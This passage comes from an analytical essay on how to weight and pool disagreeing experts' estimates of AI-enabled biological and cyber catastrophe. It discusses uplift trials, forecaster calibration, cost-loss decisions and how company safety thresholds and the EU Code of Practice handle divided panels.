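Chance variation in the trial can't explain the virologists' errors. With so few successes, the true rates could plausibly be about 3% to 15% for the internet group and 2% to 13% for the AI group. The superforecasters' 8% for the internet group is within its range, and their 16% for the AI group is just above its range. The virologists' 30% and 40% are far above both ranges.

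It is less certain that the groups of forecasters differ. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found a p-value of 0.065 for forecasts of the AI group's success rate and 0.179 for forecasts of the internet group's. Comparing superforecasters with all the domain experts gave 0.239 and 0.727. None of these differences is significant at the usual 5% level. But the tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, so a test based on ranks might have been more sensitive. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups held more than 75% of the time.

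The forecasters also answered other questions about the trial, twelve of which had known answers. The 15 people who scored best on those twelve were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If profession made no difference, a top 15 without any of the 17 virologists would occur about one time in 66. This is stronger evidence than the p-values, but the pattern was picked out after the results were known, and Parry and colleagues call the top-15 cutoff arbitrary.

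The survey had no machine learning group, so we can't tell whether machine learning experts would have done better than virologists. They might well have done worse. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Someone who knew the AI results well but knew little about laboratories could easily have expected a large effect.

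### From the trial to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. This is much closer to the kind of estimate used in a risk model. The median estimate was 0.3% for the full sample and 0.18% for the 15 most accurate forecasters in the trial.

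That gap is tiny compared with the disagreement among individuals. The middle half of estimates in the full sample ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 people who were most accurate on the trial, it ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, still a factor of more than 70. Weighting the forecasters by their accuracy on the trial would have changed the estimate of the outbreak much less than the choice between a mean and a median.

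The likely reason is that the trial measured only one factor in the risk of an outbreak, whether novices can do laboratory work. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause an outbreak, what skilled groups do, how often laboratories have accidents and how well governments respond. A forecaster can be excellent at predicting novices' performance and no better than average at judging these other factors.

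The forecasters saw only a loose connection between novices' success in the trial and the risk of an outbreak. If a repeat of the trial found that 50% of novices with AI succeeded instead of 5%, the median forecaster would put the risk at 1.3% instead of 0.3%. A tenfold increase in laboratory success would therefore raise the median estimate by a factor of about four.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of estimates also became much narrower.

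Parry and colleagues interpret the narrower range as greater consensus, though respondents' deference to one another's numbers and the loss of twelve participants may also have narrowed it. The narrowing would be good news if respondents had learned much about outbreaks from the trial, but the small shift in the median suggests they didn't think they had.

An earlier tournament, held in 2022 on threats to humanity, gave similar results. It included 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' accuracy on those 38 was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. Superforecasters and domain experts were also about equally accurate.

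*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers the superforecasters' much lower estimates of biological catastrophe, partly because of what it calls scant evidence on track records. The later results are a reason for caution about this argument. They show that the superforecasters' short-run accuracy gives little reason to believe their estimates of catastrophe, though they don't show that those estimates are wrong.

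The lack of correlation might also reflect a poor test. On average, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, people who habitually say "no" score well whether or not their reasons are good.

### Calibration questions for two professions

The choice of calibration questions can also determine who looks more accurate on a panel of machine learning experts and domain scientists. On the 2022 tournament's questions about AI benchmarks, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. On the laboratory trial, the superforecasters did better than the domain experts. Forecasters with lower estimates did worse on the benchmark questions because AI progressed faster than they expected, and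 better on the trial because AI helped novices less than people expected.

Suppose the machine learning group on the invented panel does as well as expert A on ten questions about AI and as badly as expert C on ten questions about laboratories, and the domain scientists do the reverse. Treat each group as one expert, with equal informativeness and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Calibration questions | Machine learning group's accuracy | Domain scientists' accuracy | Overall estimate |
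|---|---|---|---|
| Ten about AI | 0.83 | 0.014 | 20% |
| Ten about laboratories | 0.014 | 0.83 | 1% |
| All twenty | 0.026 | 0.026 | None |

With all twenty questions, both groups fall below the cut-off, because the same share of misses over more questions is stronger evidence of overconfidence. If the modeller lowered the cut-off to 0.01, the groups would have equal weight and the estimate would be 10.5%, the same as giving each profession an equal share without using the calibration questions.

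It would be more useful to keep the two sets of questions separate and use each to weight the experts on its own step. The machine learning experts would then get most of the weight on step 1 and the domain scientists on step 2, for a combined estimate of 5%. Unlike the version where the modeller assigns the steps, this one could produce a result nobody expected. For example, the trial suggests that virologists don't necessarily know how often novices succeed.

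Several kinds of question could serve:

- **Benchmark results.** These are cheap and plentiful, and they test what experts know about AI. The median respondent to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, badly underestimated AI's progress in virology. But the laboratory trial suggests that benchmark results can come apart from what people manage to do with a model's help.
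- **Uplift trials in laboratories.** These test both kinds of knowledge at once, because the forecaster has to judge the AI and the novice together. They are slow and expensive. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, and says it took four people more than a year.
- **Trials in cybersecurity.** Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran one for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 participants, half of whom had AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

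The cyber trial would have made a good test for a mixed panel. Predicting its results required knowing how beginners get stuck in an attack and how often the AI models would refuse to help, which happened to half the participants who had them. RAND's summary mentions no forecasts collected beforehand. If nobody recorded any, experts who have read the results can no longer be tested on them.

METR recommends recording forecasts in advance, which costs far less than running a trial, and describes the predictions for the laboratory trial as a very useful reference point. It also proposes large trials about twice a year, but a year of these might provide only a few independent tests. The laboratory trial had twelve scored questions, but anyone who correctly expected novices to struggle would have done well on most of them. The classical model treats answers as independent, so it would overstate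 how much we can learn about forecasters' accuracy from such questions.

A 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, which *The Returns to Science* cites, describes a project in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the probability of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. That period is over, so the forecasts can be scored. However, such attacks are so rare that it would probably be hard to tell whether someone who said 1% for each group was more accurate than someone who said 5%.

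Parry and colleagues also collected forecasts for a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. For the 2026 trial, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, that is 4.6 to 5.8 successes, so a result near these forecasts can't show which forecasters know more. A trial can show who forecasts better only if their forecasts differ, which is one more reason to ask machine learning experts for theirs before the next trial starts.

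## When the choice of method changes the decision

Even if no test can show which profession to believe, a decision maker may not need to know. Depending on what the safeguard costs, they may make the same choice with either group's estimate, like the planners choosing drainage pipes in Charleston.

### Comparing the cost with the loss

Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm of size L that otherwise happens with probability p. The expected loss without the safeguard is p × L, so buying it pays when

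p > C/L

On the invented panel, the domain scientists put p at 1% and the machine learning experts at 20%. If C/L is below 1%, both groups would buy the safeguard, and if it is above 20%, neither would. Every rule in the opening table gives a figure from 1% to 20%, so the choice of rule can matter only when C/L is in that range.

Anterola and colleagues note that laws in California and New York count more than $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. If L is $1 billion and C/L is 5%, then C is $50 million.

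| Rule | What counts equally | Estimate | Buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Each person | 1% | No |
| Logarithmic pool | Each person | 2.9% | No |
| Logarithmic pool | Each discipline | 4.8% | No |
| Linear pool | Each person | 7.3% | Yes |
| Linear pool | Each discipline | 10.5% | Yes |

A small change in the inputs would alter some of these answers. If the price fell to $47 million, the logarithmic pool with equal weight per discipline would also favour buying. If each discipline answers only for the step it knows, the estimate is exactly 5% and the buyer has no reason to prefer either choice. For rare events, a linear pool is almost always higher than a logarithmic one with the same weights, so the modeller's choice between them affects how readily the buyer will act.

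A buyer who thinks that one of the two groups is right only has to judge whether the machine learning experts have more than about a one in five chance of being right, not choose an exact weight. This is because the equal-share linear pool exceeds 5% once that group's weight is above 21%.

Real safeguards rarely prevent all of the harm. If this one prevented half, the probability would have to exceed 10% to justify buying it, and only the linear pool with equal weight per discipline gives a probability above that. The formula also treats a $1 billion loss as a thousand times as bad as a $1 million loss. A government that considers it more than a thousand times as bad should use a larger L.

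### What it would be worth to settle the disagreement

The same arithmetic shows how much an agency should be willing to spend to find out which group is right. With even weights and C/L = 5%, the agency's best choice is to buy the safeguard, which costs 0.05 L. Now suppose it could learn the answer first:

- If the machine learning experts are right, it buys the safeguard and pays 0.05 L.
- If the domain scientists are right, it does without and faces an expected loss of 0.01 L.

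The average is 0.03 L, so knowing the answer saves 0.02 L, or $20 million when L is $1 billion. The agency should pay no more than that for any study of the question.

The value depends on how close the decision is:

| C/L | Best choice at even weights | Value of knowing which group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Buy | 0 |
| 5% | Buy | 0.02 L |
| 10.5% | Either | 0.0475 L |
| 15% | Don't buy | 0.025 L |
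| 20% | Don't buy | 0 |

A real trial gives only a partial answer. In the earlier example, 20 volunteers attempt step 2 with usable guidance, and each has a 0.4 chance of success if the machine learning experts are right or 0.1 if the domain scientists are right. The agency should buy the safeguard if four or more succeed, and not otherwise. Under this rule, it has a 13% chance of buying by mistake if the domain scientists are right, and a 1.6% chance of declining by mistake if the machine learning experts are right. Allowing for both mistakes, the trial is worth 0.016 L, or $16 million.

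That figure assumes the same group is right about both steps. If a result on step 2 gives no information about step 1, the trial is worth about half as much, $8 million. Either amount is well above the $1.9 million that the 2025 laboratory trial cost. But if L were $100 million and the safeguard cost $5 million, the trial would be worth at most $1.6 million, so a study that expensive wouldn't pay for itself on this decision alone.

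Suppose also that a trial takes one year, and that the cost and the risk recur every year. At even weights, an agency that waits without the safeguard faces an expected loss of $105 million in that year, compared with $50 million for buying it. It should therefore buy the safeguard now and run the trial to find out whether it can stop paying later.

### What thresholds require

Hardly any published threshold compares a cost with a loss in this way. The main uses of risk estimates need different things from a panel, and they offer little guidance on what to do when it is divided:

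| Use | What it needs | Guidance on divided experts |
|---|---|---|
| Company capability thresholds | A yes or no about what a model can do | None in the wording of the thresholds |
| Proposed Bayesian networks | One probability distribution per variable | Combine the opinions, preferably by simple rules |
| The EU Code of Practice | Probability and severity, in almost any format, and a safety margin | None in the measures on estimating and accepting risk |
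| Ranking safeguards | An order of priority | Agreement on the order may be enough |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that companies find it harder to justify their safeguards because capability thresholds measure only a source of risk. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is about additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

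The disciplinary split matters much less for a threshold like OpenAI's, because evaluators can test what a model does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, after further evaluations, the company believed its model Astra met the "Critical" cyber threshold. It had earlier said only that Astra might. The definition concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and applying it doesn't require a pooled probability of harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later OpenAI proposal for industry-wide limits that would also rest on capability measures, mainly perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

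However, a capability threshold avoids the disagreement by leaving out part of the risk. For the invented panel, it would cover step 1 and ignore step 2, which the domain scientists know best. A threshold based on expected harm, like Google DeepMind's, depends on both steps, so all of the panel's disagreement matters.

Some frameworks mix the two approaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the developer promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario that the developer can't mitigate. Below that threshold, the developer weighs risks against benefits. This is a cost and loss comparison without numbers, so a company whose advisers estimated the risk at 1% and 20% could defend either decision.

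In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues criticise companies' reliance on strict yes-or-no cut-offs and propose replacing them with probabilities from a Bayesian network. The network could give the probability that a risk is "Low", "Medium", "High" or "Intolerable". They acknowledge that experts often disagree about how severe the threats are, but want elicitation to end in "a single probability distribution" for each uncertain quantity.

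They also suggest weighting experts' estimates by how confident the experts are, as if each estimate came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose a modeller does this for step 2. If the domain scientists' 0.1 counts as 40 cases and the machine learning experts' 0.4 counts as 10, the combined figure is 8 out of 50, or 0.16. If the confidence levels are reversed, it is 17 out of 50, or 0.34. As with the logarithmic pool, the result is closer to the more confident group's estimate.

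A single distribution can still show the disagreement between machine learning experts and domain scientists. If the network randomly draws one group for each run, half the runs put the chance of a successful attack above 10%. Even if society considers a 10% chance intolerable, somebody still has to decide what share of runs above 10% should make a company stop. Jackson and colleagues say that where to set the line for intolerable risk is a question for society, not statistics, and the same is true of choosing this share.

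### Who has to prove what

Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims such as "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which a regulator could compare with a limit. When a panel's estimates form two clusters, the exact weights hardly affect whether a 90% confidence requirement is met.

Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of a successful attack, and each group has more than 10% of the weight. A company that must show with 90% confidence that the risk is below the limit will fail, because the machine learning experts put the risk at 20%. A regulator that must show with 90% confidence that the risk is above the limit will also fail, because the domain scientists put it at 1%. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. This is true for any split of the twelve seats except eleven to one. With only one machine learning expert,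 for example, that group's weight is 8%, and the company passes.

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues also suggests that a model used to set or enforce a threshold may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. It adds that many current methods may give only lower bounds, since they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. Because the missing scenarios could only add to the risk, a lower bound can show that the risk is over the limit but not that it is under.

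### The European Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers risk assessment. Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they can choose from many formats, including a label such as "moderate", a matrix, a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or a full distribution. The Code lists expert panels as one way to gather information.

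For the invented panel, a company could report "1–20%", "7.3%" or "moderate". The permitted formats allow all three, but only the range suggests to a regulator that the experts disagreed.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is a separate step. Companies define tiers by what their models can do and may add risk estimates. They then apply a safety margin, which has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including the accuracy of similar past assessments. Disagreement between professions is clearly a kind of uncertainty, but the chapter doesn't specify how large a margin that disagreement requires.

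The safety margin and the pooling rule can offset each other. A company that uses the median of 1% and a tenfold margin would treat the risk as 10%. Another that uses the linear pool of 10.5% and a twofold margin would treat it as 21%, although its margin looks less careful. A regulator therefore can't judge a margin without knowing how the company combined its experts' answers. Regulators can ask about this under the Code, because companies must give the EU's AI Office a report with details of their margins and their justification for considering the risks acceptable.

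The choice of method may also push companies towards settling disagreements. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that risk modelling should inform the design of model evaluations, which can include human uplift studies. If a company's risk model shows that machine learning experts and domain scientists disagree most about how well novices use an AI system's advice, a trial with novices would be an obvious evaluation to run.

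### When only the order matters

Agencies and companies often have a fixed budget and want to know which safeguard to buy first. The workshop paper argues that agreement among models may matter more for such decisions than absolute accuracy. Two models could give very different figures for annual damage and still both rank safeguard A above B and B above C.

The two groups will prefer the same safeguard if they agree on the proportion by which each safeguard reduces the chance of a step, however much they disagree about the chances themselves. Suppose one safeguard halves the chance of step 1, and another cuts the chance of step 2 to 30% of its former value. Because the overall probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, it falls to 50% of its former value with the first safeguard and 30% with the second. The machine learning experts' 20% becomes 10% or 6%, and the domain scientists'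 1% becomes 0.5% or 0.3%, so both groups prefer the second safeguard.

The agreement can fail when a safeguard sets a ceiling instead. Suppose safeguard A keeps the chance of step 1 from exceeding 0.2, and safeguard B halves the chance of step 2:

| | Machine learning experts | Domain scientists | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Safeguard A | 8% | 1% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
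| Safeguard B | 10% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Both pools give each discipline equal weight. The machine learning experts prefer A, but A makes no difference under the domain scientists' figures, which already put step 1 below the ceiling. A ranks higher under the linear pool and B under the logarithmic pool, so the safeguard the agency buys depends on the pooling rule. An agency should therefore rank the safeguards separately with each group's figures before it relies on a combined ranking.

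*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would be effective, rather than asking for probabilities. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most agreement, at 70% to 91% across the types of risk. Third-party audits before a model's release had 62% to 87%. These ranges overlap so much that the order near the top is uncertain. The percentages also reflect how many experts think a measure works, not how much harm it prevents, so a measure that everyone thinks helps a little could rank above a stronger one that divides the panel.

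An agency also can't use a ranking to decide how much to spend in total, or how to divide money between defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both decisions depend on how large the risks are, which is what the professions disagree about.

### Acting on the higher estimate

Some people would resolve the disagreement by using the higher of the two groups' estimates whenever the harm could be catastrophic. This argument has force because the two possible mistakes have unequal costs. At C/L = 5%, an agency that skips the safeguard when the machine learning experts are right loses 0.15 L more than if it had bought it, while an agency that buys the safeguard when the domain scientists are right wastes 0.04 L.

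Jackson and colleagues note that people mostly don't choose their exposure to AI-enabled attacks, that companies and governments control the risk, and that public pressure for safer standards works slowly. If the people who would be harmed had a say, they might well ask for more caution than a company would choose.

But the unequal costs don't justify using 20% in every case. Suppose the agency wants to minimize its worst possible mistake. Going without the safeguard could cost up to 0.2 L − C more than buying it, and buying it could waste up to C − 0.01 L. These amounts are equal when C/L is 10.5%, so the agency should buy the safeguard when C/L is below that. A linear pool with equal weight per discipline gives the same cut-off, and it isn't an especially precautionary method.

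If the agency uses the higher figure instead, it will buy at any price up to 20% of L. At C/L = 19%, it would pay $190 million to prevent a $1 billion harm, but if the domain scientists are right, the expected harm it prevents is only $10 million.

Precautions also have drawbacks besides their price. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Restrictions on biological questions can hinder medical research, and under the EU Code, methods should reduce biological risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical uses. Money spent on one risk also can't be spent on others. Suppose an agency can afford to address only one of two equally harmful risks. One of the panel's two groups puts the first risk at 20% and the other group puts it at 1%, while both put the second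 at 15%. If the agency uses the higher estimate for each risk, it will address the first, although the second is more likely on the equal-weight average (15% against 10.5%).

The Code's precautionary principle mentions risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. It says companies should consider how quickly AI is advancing and spreading when they identify risks, but it doesn't say to use the highest estimate.

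The most serious problem with using the higher figure is that it rewards people for choosing experts who give high estimates. If the highest individual estimate sets the result, adding experts can raise it but never lower it. Suppose one expert in twenty would say 60%. A panel of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one such expert, and a panel of 40 has an 87% chance. An advocate for strict rules needs to recruit only one of them. An expert who knows that the highest estimate will be used also has a reason to exaggerate, and nobody can offset this by giving a lower figure.

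Using the higher group's average reduces the effect of a single high estimate. If one of the four machine learning experts says 60% and the others say 20%, the group's average is 30%. But an advocate could then argue that the most worried experts are a separate discipline. A company has the opposite incentive, to leave the worried profession off the panel. Without the machine learning experts, the higher average falls from 20% to 1%, and the linear pool with equal weight per discipline falls from 10.5% to 1%. The precautionary rule therefore gives a company more to gain from choosing its own panel than the linear pool does.

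The workshop paper doesn't discuss this rule, but it describes similar pressures. The workshop's participants liked the idea of an assessment body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but noted that governments with an interest in low estimates had been able to pressure that panel. AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to do the same. The paper also reports the view that no organisation should audit a developer and also provide services to it.

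An agency can limit these problems by having an independent body choose the panel and by fixing the quotas and the pooling rule in advance. It can also act on the higher estimate only for a year while a trial runs, then drop the safeguard if the result favours the lower estimate. An unnecessary safeguard would then last only a year. This gives companies a reason to pay for good trials, but also to design trials that novices are likely to fail, so somebody else should run them.
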